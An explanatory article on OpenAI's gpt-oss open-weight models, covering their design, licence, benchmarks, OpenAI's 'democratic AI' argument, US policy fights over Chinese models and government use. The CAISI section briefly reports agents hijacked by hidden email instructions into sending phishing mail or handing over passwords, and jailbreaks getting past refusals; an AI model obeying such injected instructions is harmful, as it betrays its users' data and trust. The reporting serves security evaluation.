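# OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight models and the case for spreading democratic AI abroad

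## What OpenAI released in August 2025

gpt-oss is the name of two language models that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published for anyone to download on 5 August 2025. The larger is gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. They were the company's first downloadable language models since GPT-2, which, as Jackson (2025) notes in *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019*, dates from 2019. OpenAI also gave the release a political purpose: in its launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), it wrote that broad access to capable American models "helps expand democratic AI rails".

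### Weights and kinds of openness

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and then they stay fixed. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights through a series of layers to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Anyone who has the file of weights and a fairly short program to run it has a working model. The file for gpt-oss-120b is 60.8 gibibytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

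Most people use hosted models, which run on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company and are accessed over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that others can run it themselves. Open source also covers the complete source code, training data and methods, as Singh explained for Reuters in *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*.

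| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Fully open-source AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | The answers | The weights and the model's design | The training data and training code as well |
| What the user can change | The instructions, and whatever settings the developer offers | The weights themselves, by further training (fine-tuning) | Any step, including the original training |
| What the user can keep | Nothing, if the developer withdraws the model | A working copy | A working copy and the means to rebuild it |

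Few models that people call open are open source in this sense. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for. Full openness is still possible, since Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code.

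gpt-oss is open-weight, in spite of a name that borrows the usual abbreviation for open-source software. On its help page OpenAI answers the question whether the models are open source by saying that it uses the terms "open models" and "open-weight".

### From GPT-2 to the release

After GPT-2, OpenAI published the weights of some other kinds of models, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text. It did not publish the weights of its language models. Customers used those through ChatGPT or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's servers.

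In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that could reason through hard problems at a much lower cost than its American rivals. Other Chinese open models followed, including Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in January that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about opening its models (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

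On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model with reasoning abilities within months. The company still had much to decide about it, and planned to meet developers, first in San Francisco and then in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, to ask what would make it useful and later to let them try prototypes.

In July OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely. Altman wanted more safety tests, according to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, which explains that a company cannot withdraw weights people have already downloaded, as it could a closed model. OpenAI makes the same point in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document released with the models. The weights appeared on 5 August on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

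OpenAI told reporters that it was simply giving users what they wanted. Goldman called the release a strategic response to open competitors. The timing fits Goldman's explanation better, since the admission and the plan both came after R1, but it does not show that OpenAI would have kept its models closed without DeepSeek.

### The two models

Both models take in and produce only text. They are reasoning models, which means they write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

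| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts active for each token | 4 | 4 |
| Memory needed | 80 GB | 16 GB |

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called a mixture of experts. Most of the weights in each layer of gpt-oss-120b sit in 128 separate blocks, the "experts". When a token reaches the layer, it has the form of a list of 2,880 numbers. A small component, the router, multiplies that list by a matrix and so produces one score for each expert. The computer runs only the four experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs together, giving the higher scores more influence. If the four scores are s₁ to s₄, the output of expert i counts with the weight

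exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)]

and these four weights add up to one. In the next layer the same token may go to four quite different experts. Nobody assigns the experts their subjects; the division of labour comes out of training.

The figure of 5.1 billion follows from the parameter counts in the model card. The expert blocks hold 114.7 billion of the larger model's parameters, and each token uses four of 128 experts, or about 3.6 billion parameters. Every token also passes through the attention weights (0.96 billion), which relate it to the text before it, and an output layer of about 0.58 billion. The total is 5.1 billion, about 4 per cent of the model. The smaller model also runs four experts per token, but out of only 32, so it uses about 17 per cent of its weights. It has less than a fifth of the larger model's parameters but does roughly 70 per cent as much computation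 per token.

This design reduces computation but not memory use, because any expert may be needed for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded. OpenAI therefore stored the expert weights in a compressed format. The larger model fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one fits on a machine with 16 GB, such as a laptop.

The models can process up to 128,000 tokens at once, about the length of a novel. Users can also control how long the models reason by writing a sentence in the opening instructions that sets the effort to low, medium or high. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, gpt-oss-120b got 50.4 per cent right at low effort, 80.0 at medium and 92.5 at high, without using other software. Longer reasoning takes more time and computing, and gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of more than 20,000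 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem.

OpenAI trained both models on trillions of tokens of text, most of it English, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. Their knowledge cutoff is June 2024. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, and the smaller one took slightly more than a tenth as much. OpenAI then trained them further with methods similar to those used for its hosted reasoning models, including training them to search the web, run Python code and call functions that a developer supplies. Whoever runs the models has to provide those tools.

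### What the licence allows and what OpenAI kept

OpenAI released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, and sell products built on them. Many Chinese open models use the same licence, as VentureBeat pointed out in *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models*, so the licence gave the American models no advantage or disadvantage against them.

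A separate *USAGE POLICY* is two sentences long. In the first, OpenAI states its aim that people use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically" while having as much control as possible over how they use them. The word "democratically" creates no duty. The second sentence requires users to comply with applicable law, which they must do anyway, so the policy adds almost nothing to the licence.

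OpenAI does not offer the models in ChatGPT or through its API. The weights are free, but users have to pay for hardware or a hosting company to run them. OpenAI receives no data from people who run the models on their own machines and gives them no technical support.

OpenAI released the weights and a model card for gpt-oss but held back the training data and training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index, a database that grades models on how open they are. Outsiders can therefore adapt the models but cannot reproduce their training or check the data used. OpenAI also kept its stronger models closed, including GPT-5, which the industry then expected within weeks.

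Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that OpenAI deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known components so that it could release something useful without leaking the techniques behind its best models. Goldman, who reports this view, also mistakenly claims that OpenAI did not describe the routing mechanism of gpt-oss. The model card explains the routing step by step and gives the number of active experts as 4 of 128, not 12 of 64 as Goldman writes. OpenAI withheld information about its data, training and other models, but little about the architecture of these two.

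### How the models scored

OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with its own hosted models, chiefly o4-mini and o3-mini, two smaller reasoning models it sold at the time. In its launch post, OpenAI said that gpt-oss-120b reached "near-parity" with o4-mini on core reasoning tests and that gpt-oss-20b performed about as well as o3-mini. It also reported that the larger model beat o4-mini on several tests, including competition mathematics and health questions.

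With tools, gpt-oss-120b solved 97.9 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems and gpt-oss-20b solved 98.7 per cent, a difference too small to show which model was better. The gap was wider on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1 per cent and gpt-oss-20b, which is smaller and can store fewer facts, scored 71.5 per cent.

The multilingual results deserve more attention because the release was meant for use abroad. The test was a general-knowledge exam professionally translated into fourteen languages. On average, gpt-oss-120b scored 81.3 per cent, just above o3-mini's 80.7 and below o4-mini's 85.2. It scored 84.6 in French, but 72.3 in Swahili and 62.4 in Yoruba. In the latter two languages it trailed both o3-mini and o4-mini, which scored 81.3 and 70.8. Near-parity with o4-mini was a fair description of its performance in the larger European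 languages but overstated its performance in Yoruba.

OpenAI declined to publish comparisons with DeepSeek or Qwen, but others did so within a day. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, ranked gpt-oss-120b first among American open-weight models. In the results quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), gpt-oss-120b beat o3-mini but trailed o4-mini, the latest DeepSeek R1 (59 on Artificial Analysis's index) and a large Qwen3 model (64). Both Chinese models were considerably bigger, and Artificial Analysis judged gpt-oss-120b the most capable model that could run on a single H100.

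These results are now history. In autumn 2026 gpt-oss-120b scored 12 on a later and harder version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*, while OpenAI's own hosted GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38 at almost the same price per token. Among open-weight models it has long lost its place near the top: on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the field and Amazon's Ergo led the American part of it, as Raschka (2026) shows in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

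### OpenAI's later open-weight models

OpenAI has published more weights since August 2025, all for narrower purposes. On 29 October 2025 it released *gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), two fine-tuned versions of the gpt-oss models that classify content under a written policy. A website operator gives the model a post and a policy, such as one on posts about cheating in a video game, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's Hugging Face page also offers circuit-sparsity, a text model with 0.4 billion parameters, which is far too small to replace gpt-oss.

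OpenAI later released Privacy Filter, on 22 April 2026 according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). The model finds names, account numbers and other personal details in text so that software can mask them. OpenAI adapted it from a language model, but it only labels text and does not write any.

None of these is a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss, and OpenAI had not released one by 10 November 2026. In July 2026 the company's Hugging Face page still presented the two models as its "new open-weight language models". Its list of releases, as of 10 November, covers 9 July to 4 November 2026 and includes no open-weight model. Mozilla wrote in September that "a major US lab" had returned to open weights over the summer, but it did not name the lab, and nothing on OpenAI's list fits the description. OpenAI has continued to use gpt-oss-120b,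 which was among the models it used to measure Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI, in the chip's first results, published on 25 August 2026.

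## The argument that American open weights spread democratic AI

OpenAI made its political case for gpt-oss in a short essay that it published on the same day as the weights. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) moves quickly from claim to claim, but the argument comes down to five premises:

1. The country whose AI models spread furthest shapes the standards that other countries follow.
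2. A government or company that adopts an American model joins an ecosystem with "democratic norms".
3. Some countries, which OpenAI calls "swing states" after the undecided states in American elections, have yet to choose between democratic and autocratic AI.
4. Powerful open-weight models from the United States give those countries an incentive to choose democratic AI.
5. Once many developers use the same tools, each improvement helps all the others, which strengthens the choice. OpenAI's precedent is Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the world's servers.

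If all five premises hold, giving away gpt-oss draws undecided countries towards the United States and keeps them there. OpenAI gives each premise a sentence or two and little evidence.

Neither the essay nor the launch post mentions China, but "autocratic AI" very likely refers to Chinese AI. The open models that gpt-oss competed with came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. In October 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was more direct, telling a conference in Dublin that companies using Chinese models should consider "safety and security elements" and that "you want to be on more Western models on the cyber front". These quotations come from *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), in which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times gives a hostile account of a Bloomberg report.

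The essay also ties the release to US policy. In its March 2025 submission to the White House science office for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI called open versus closed models "a false choice" because the two together encourage "the building of AI on American rails". The White House published the plan in July. According to OpenAI, it emphasises that open-weight models can strengthen American leadership in AI, support academic research and spread across industry and government.

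The Linux comparison is weaker than it looks. Linux developers contribute changes to a shared codebase, and the best go into the next version. Fine-tuning a copy of gpt-oss does not change OpenAI's model. Developers do share the software for running and adapting models, but much of it works with Chinese weights too. Linux is also not evidence that software spreads the politics of the country where it began. Linus Torvalds started it in Helsinki, and it runs servers in both democracies and autocracies.

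### Four meanings of "democratic"

OpenAI uses "democratic" and related words for several different things, and gpt-oss does not have all of them.

| Meaning | OpenAI's nearest wording | Does gpt-oss meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Made in a democracy | "US-led democratic AI" | Yes |
| Available to many | "democratizing access to AI" | Largely. The weights are free, but the larger model needs costly hardware and both are weaker in some languages |
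| Gives answers free of state censorship | "intellectual freedom" | Probably, though most of the evidence concerns other American models |
| Governed by the people it affects | "democratic norms" | No |

Availability cannot distinguish democratic AI from autocratic AI, because DeepSeek's weights are also free to download. OpenAI alone governed the development of gpt-oss, choosing the training data and deciding which requests the models should refuse. It asked developers for their views before the release but gave them no vote. People who download the weights govern their own copy, but when a government runs a copy, its citizens have only as much say over it as the government allows.

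So the argument depends on the third meaning. If a model's answers reflect its country of origin, the choice between American and Chinese weights matters politically even when both are free.

### What CAISI measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, has tested Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives, as the AI Action Plan required. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 and gpt-oss. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American models did.

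The underlying rates were low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 per cent of English answers and 12 per cent of Chinese answers, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The gap in English was only about twofold.

Language mattered even more in the next test. Later in 2025 CAISI put a larger set of questions to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages and calculated the average share of CCP talking points that its answers agreed with. The score was about 26 per cent in Chinese, similar to that of DeepSeek's most censored model, but 7 per cent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. (The change of questions means that these figures cannot be set beside the September ones.)

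This complicates OpenAI's argument, because people in a swing state who used Kimi K2 Thinking in Spanish or Arabic would have seen almost none of this censorship. It mostly affects people who use the model in Chinese, who are not the audience OpenAI had in mind. The test also counts Beijing's talking points but not Washington's.

There is little evidence on censorship in gpt-oss itself. The Kimi censorship test used GPT-5 as its American model, and gpt-oss appeared only in the capability results. NIST's summary of the DeepSeek study gives one combined censorship figure for the American models, with no separate figure for gpt-oss.

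CAISI found much larger differences in security. An attacker can hijack an AI agent that reads a user's email by sending a message with hidden instructions, which the agent then follows. In simulations, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or handed over passwords. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

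One Chinese developer, Z.ai, closed much of the hijacking gap within a year, which suggests that security depends more on a developer's effort than on its country. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the newer open-weight model. Attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model still succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against American closed models. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. The report did not test for censorship.

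CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the DeepSeek results when he called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His view is a reason for caution about the first study, but CAISI later praised parts of GLM-5.2, which suggests that its testers report what they find.

Their figures also bear on the fourth premise, that free weights give countries an incentive. Chinese weights are free too, so gpt-oss had to attract countries through quality or trust. Three months after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven of CAISI's eight capability tests, and gpt-oss scored lowest of the seven models on the multilingual test. Chinese models also became more competitive on running costs. In 2025 one American model did similar work to DeepSeek V3.1 for 35 per cent less, but in CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4, the Chinese model was more cost-efficient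 than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

### Downloading and retraining

An autocracy can download gpt-oss as easily as a democracy can, and OpenAI cannot take it back. The company's defenders can reply that China gained little, since it already had comparable models. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries most that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he calls it "irrelevant" whether those models are open.

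That reply weakens OpenAI's case. If an autocracy can run gpt-oss without becoming any more democratic, then using an American model does not in itself bring democratic norms, which contradicts the second premise. By the same reasoning, a democracy can run Alibaba's Qwen and stay a democracy.

Fine-tuning weakens the link further. A ministry could train gpt-oss to repeat its government's official line, and a company elsewhere could train a Chinese model to stop repeating Beijing's. But retraining takes skill and money, so many users will get whatever answers the original developer built in. A better reply is that nobody can fully inspect a model. "We might not know what's in there," the Stanford computer scientist James Landay warns in Krywko (2026), *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. If tests can miss something, it is reasonable to ask who made the model and which courts and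 journalists can hold that company to account.

This is the best argument for caring about a model's origin, but OpenAI weakened it by keeping the training data for gpt-oss private. A foreign government has to trust OpenAI about what is in the model, just as it would have to trust the developers of most Chinese models.

### Commercial motives

OpenAI also had business reasons for the release. One was pressure from DeepSeek, though the company had considered using an open model against competitors long before DeepSeek released R1. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it "before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Altman wrote that such releases help discourage others from publishing similarly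 powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which came to light in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*.

OpenAI did not release that model, and a 2022 email cannot show why the company released gpt-oss three years later. But the email does show that OpenAI's leaders understood that free weights hurt weaker competitors. The 2025 essay mentions only the friendlier effect, that free weights bring in more people to build and share.

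OpenAI can have both commercial and democratic motives for releasing open models. On launch day Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called them "complementary to the other products that we release", according to Fortune (2025). A developer who starts with gpt-oss may later pay for a stronger hosted model, which would benefit OpenAI whether or not any country became more democratic.

### Dean Ball and "AI communism"

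In mid-July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American hosted models, and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had recently become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded with a long post on X. The blogger thezvi reproduces it in full in *On Kimi K3*.

Ball praised the model but called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they deter spending on the data centres that frontier AI needs. If open weights came to dominate, Ball wrote, the result would probably be "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. As evidence, Ball recalled being lobbied while in government for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models with a subsidy and then give them away.

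In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models, accepts the first step, that strong free models cut the closed labs' profit margins, leaving them less to reinvest and making it harder to raise money. He thinks this is good for society because it spreads AI more widely and allows more time to deal with its problems, and he thinks the remark about communism "missed the mark". The step to state provision is the weak one. Krywko's report in *Scientific American* describes how Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to K3 while other companies run the model on their own computers, making it more widely available than Moonshot could alone. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects both of Ball's claims as misunderstandings of how markets create value.

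Ball caused more trouble with another passage, where he guessed that the Trump administration would come to see creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models as its "best strategy". For example, agencies could issue bulletins about possible backdoors, and these "needn't be that well justified". Regulated companies would then avoid the models even without a ban.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI chief and still an outside adviser, replied that the leading closed labs (OpenAI and Anthropic) were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

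Ball then said that the passage was a prediction, not a recommendation, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Some coverage missed this distinction, including it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models*, which describes Ball as calling for regulation. The wording supports Ball, since the passage opens with "I would guess" and ends by assuming that the government will do "some version of this". But the passage also explains how to do it and how far to go, and even thezvi, who defends Ball, calls it "a subtle hint".

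In a later statement, Ball stood by an argument from 2024 that the United States would need to lead in open-source AI to set the global standard. That is the first premise of OpenAI's essay. But Ball now adds that the most capable models are approaching the point where publishing their weights is too dangerous.

### The debate over banning Chinese models

Officials had considered restricting Chinese models before Ball's post. In 2025 they weighed putting Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that colleagues who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and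 more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Kimi K3 revived the plans. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter supporting open weights. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban. The administration then backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

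As a company, OpenAI has not publicly changed its position. Brockman told reporters on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing". OpenAI also told the Times that open and closed models both have a role, much as it had told the White House in March 2025. It told the newspaper that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness.

OpenAI may have acted differently in private. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying behind the scenes for restrictions on Chinese open models, and The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* contrasts this with OpenAI's signature on the letter. A company can support open weights and still want limits on Chinese ones, but such lobbying would fit poorly with a strategy of winning countries over by offering them something better. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies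 say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts the public statements on all sides and suggests that OpenAI's main worry is the government deciding which models companies may sell.

No general ban followed. In August, the White House left open models out of its voluntary AI framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had still not blacklisted the Chinese developers over claims that they had copied American models. Congress was working on narrower limits. One House bill would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A clause in the Senate's defence bill would keep models from ten named companies out of the Pentagon, along with any models substantially derived from them, so fine-tuning a model would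 not exempt it. Neither measure was law at that point.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on an investigation into Chinese models. The report describes China's open weights as a deliberate strategy "to expand global dependence", which is OpenAI's first premise applied to China instead of the United States. The committee also found that, fifteen months after gpt-oss came out, the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. The report's first group of recommendations is about building one.

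## How governments can use the models, and which models they chose

OpenAI makes agreements with governments through OpenAI for Countries, a programme that began on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, its data-centre project with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI (2025) offered partner countries help building data centres on their own territory, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and a start-up fund with money from both sides. Partners would in turn invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI said it would coordinate with the US government and wanted ten projects in the first phase.

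The same announcement defines democratic AI as AI that protects "long-standing democratic principles", such as free competition and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Fortune (2025) reported later that month that the first pilot was in the United Arab Emirates. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, so OpenAI evidently did not require its partners to be democracies.

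OpenAI added gpt-oss to the programme on the day it released the models. It recommended them for places where data cannot leave the country and a government cannot use another company's cloud. Other parts of the programme have little to do with open weights. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI and Chile agreed to work on AI in public administration, training for civil servants and help for start-ups. The agreement is non-binding and sets no investment, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026).

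### Three ways to run a model

A government that wants to keep its data within the country can use a hosted model with local storage, a hosted model in a local data centre, or its own copy of gpt-oss.

| | Hosted model, data stored in the country | Hosted model in a data centre in the country | Self-hosted gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | OpenAI and its cloud suppliers | OpenAI, on servers in the country | The government |
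| Who sees the data | OpenAI's systems, which may process it abroad unless the contract forbids this | OpenAI's systems, inside the country | The government |
| Who can fine-tune | The government, only through services OpenAI offers | The same, unless the contract adds more | The government, without permission |
| Who supplies updates | OpenAI | OpenAI | The government's own engineers, or OpenAI if it publishes new weights |
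| Who can switch it off | OpenAI, its suppliers or the US government | The same, and also the host country | The government |

Moving the servers into the country gives local courts and police power over the building, but OpenAI still runs the model. The local partner may also own the site. Under the plan for Stargate Norway, OpenAI would be a customer of a data centre owned equally by Nscale, a British infrastructure company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group.

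A government can also pay a local company to run gpt-oss for it. That company can see the government's data and cut off the service, but the government can hire a competitor to run the same weights.

### The June 2026 export-control order

A hosted model can suddenly become unavailable. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the American company Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

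The government was apparently concerned about a jailbreak that gave users access to the models' cybersecurity skills. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and that other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws.

Storing data or running servers outside the United States did not protect customers from losing access. Amazon's cloud division, which also sells access to Anthropic's models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. A ministry using Fable 5 from a data centre in its own capital would have lost access too.

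Two weeks later the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the exemption covered American organisations that run critical infrastructure. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, once the government had relaxed the controls.

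OpenAI's customers faced a milder form of the same problem in late June, when the company first released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request.

The legal basis for the order was new. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, but the letter treated remote access to a model as one. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to many other American cloud services. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government had not published the letter. Foreign governments therefore could not read the terms on which they had lost access.

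The same department also promotes American AI abroad. It supports OpenAI's partnership with Chile through an export programme in which OpenAI calls itself an "anchor partner".

Nobody could have switched off a downloaded copy of gpt-oss in this way, but self-hosting protects only the copy a government already has. The US government could still restrict sales of the chips that run it or discourage OpenAI from publishing a successor. The order also affected models far stronger than gpt-oss, and a ministry that relies only on gpt-oss goes without such models. It could instead use a hosted model for ordinary work and keep gpt-oss for secret records and emergencies.

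### A ministry whose records may not leave the country

Suppose a justice ministry wants to summarise case files that the law forbids it to send abroad. It has engineers and a secure computer room, and has to decide what hardware to buy. That depends mainly on memory. Computers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, and at that size gpt-oss-120b would need

117 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 234 billion bytes, or 234 GB.

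The weights alone would nearly fill three 80 GB chips. OpenAI's compressed format uses about 4.25 bits per parameter, which gives

117 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 62 GB.

This estimate is slightly too low because OpenAI compressed only the expert weights. The model card lists 114.71 billion expert parameters, which take up 60.9 GB at 4.25 bits each. The other 2.12 billion parameters take up 4.2 GB at 16 bits each. The total of about 65 GB agrees with the published file size of 60.8 gibibytes, since a gibibyte is about 1.07 GB.

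One 80 GB chip therefore has about 15 GB left for the text being processed. The model stores 1,024 numbers per layer for each token it has read, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. Half of the 36 layers use only the last 128 tokens and need very little space. Across the other 18, each token takes up about 37 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A text of the maximum length needs 4.8 GB, so one chip could hold at most three. It could instead hold about a hundred requests of 4,000 tokens each, before counting the memory that the software needs. A ministry with thousands of staff would need more chips, but not a national supercomputer.

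The ministry would still depend on foreign chips, probably from Nvidia. It would also need engineers to run, secure and update the system, and to watch for misuse that OpenAI can no longer see. In a Mozilla survey of 1,411 developers, 27 per cent named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, 24 per cent named maintenance and 23 per cent named the complexity of deployment. Developers were 12 percentage points less likely to put open models into production than closed ones. Larger companies did no better with open models than smaller ones, so Mozilla blamed poor tools more than small budgets.

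Keeping up with newer models is another problem. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024, so staff would have to give it the text of any later law. OpenAI keeps improving its hosted models, and on 26 October 2026 it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, which can operate a computer. The ministry could switch to a newer open-weight model from another developer, but its hardware would limit the choice. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best model that could run on a single chip scored 23 points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that could run on a whole server scored 10 points below.

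gpt-oss cannot read images, so the ministry would need other software to turn scanned files into text. Language may matter more. In Spanish the smaller model scored 4.7 points below the larger one on OpenAI's multilingual exam, but in Yoruba it scored 12.3 points lower, at 50.1 per cent. Saving money on hardware would therefore cost a Nigerian ministry working in Yoruba more accuracy than a Spanish one. The exam did not cover Swedish at all, although a Swedish organisation was one of OpenAI's first partners for the models.

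### Who has used gpt-oss

AI Sweden (2025), a national centre for applied AI, tested gpt-oss before its release. It leads a project to build Svea, a shared digital assistant for Swedish public bodies that can summarise texts, classify documents and help officials prepare decisions. At the time, 55 public bodies were taking part, including more than a fifth of Sweden's municipalities. More than 300 of their employees had helped create a database of over 200,000 labelled examples. AI Sweden planned to fine-tune gpt-oss so that it would better understand Swedish legal and administrative language.

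The tests ran on Nvidia-equipped servers owned by the Swedish company Airon. Airon says its platform is outside US jurisdiction, but this is a supplier's description of its own product, and the platform still depends on American chips.

Svea has since become a working prototype. More than 60 public bodies now take part, and AI Sweden says that thousands of people use it in their daily work. They may not be using gpt-oss, because AI Sweden designed Svea to work with any open language model. In the project's third phase, from December 2025 to October 2026, the participants planned to collect more data and train shared models for the public sector, according to *Phase 3* by Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency. There is good evidence that gpt-oss was tested in Sweden, but it is unclear whether it went into service.

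Orange, the French telecommunications company, was another early partner. On launch day, Orange (2025) said it would run both models in its own data centres, where it could keep customers' data in their own countries. It also planned to fine-tune the models for African languages and later give the adapted versions to local governments for public services. The fine-tuning would help with one of gpt-oss's clearest weaknesses, but the announcement describes only plans.

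Other companies sell access to the models. Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati technology group G42, offers both models on its cloud for customers with strict rules about data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Core42 Deploys OpenAI GPT-OSS Models for Sovereign AI Access*. That makes gpt-oss available in the UAE, the first OpenAI for Countries partner. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers them in GovCloud, its separate service for US government work. The availability of the models through these suppliers does not show that any ministry uses them.

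None of these cases documents a national government running gpt-oss as a regular service. Austria appears to have gone further with a European model. 0dev's *Austria Rolls Out GovGPT AI Platform Using Mistral and Open WebUI* reports that the country's GovGPT system, for up to 250,000 public employees, uses open weights from the French company Mistral in the federal data centre. The details need caution because the source is a short item on a small technology site, but governments that want local control are not limited to American and Chinese weights.

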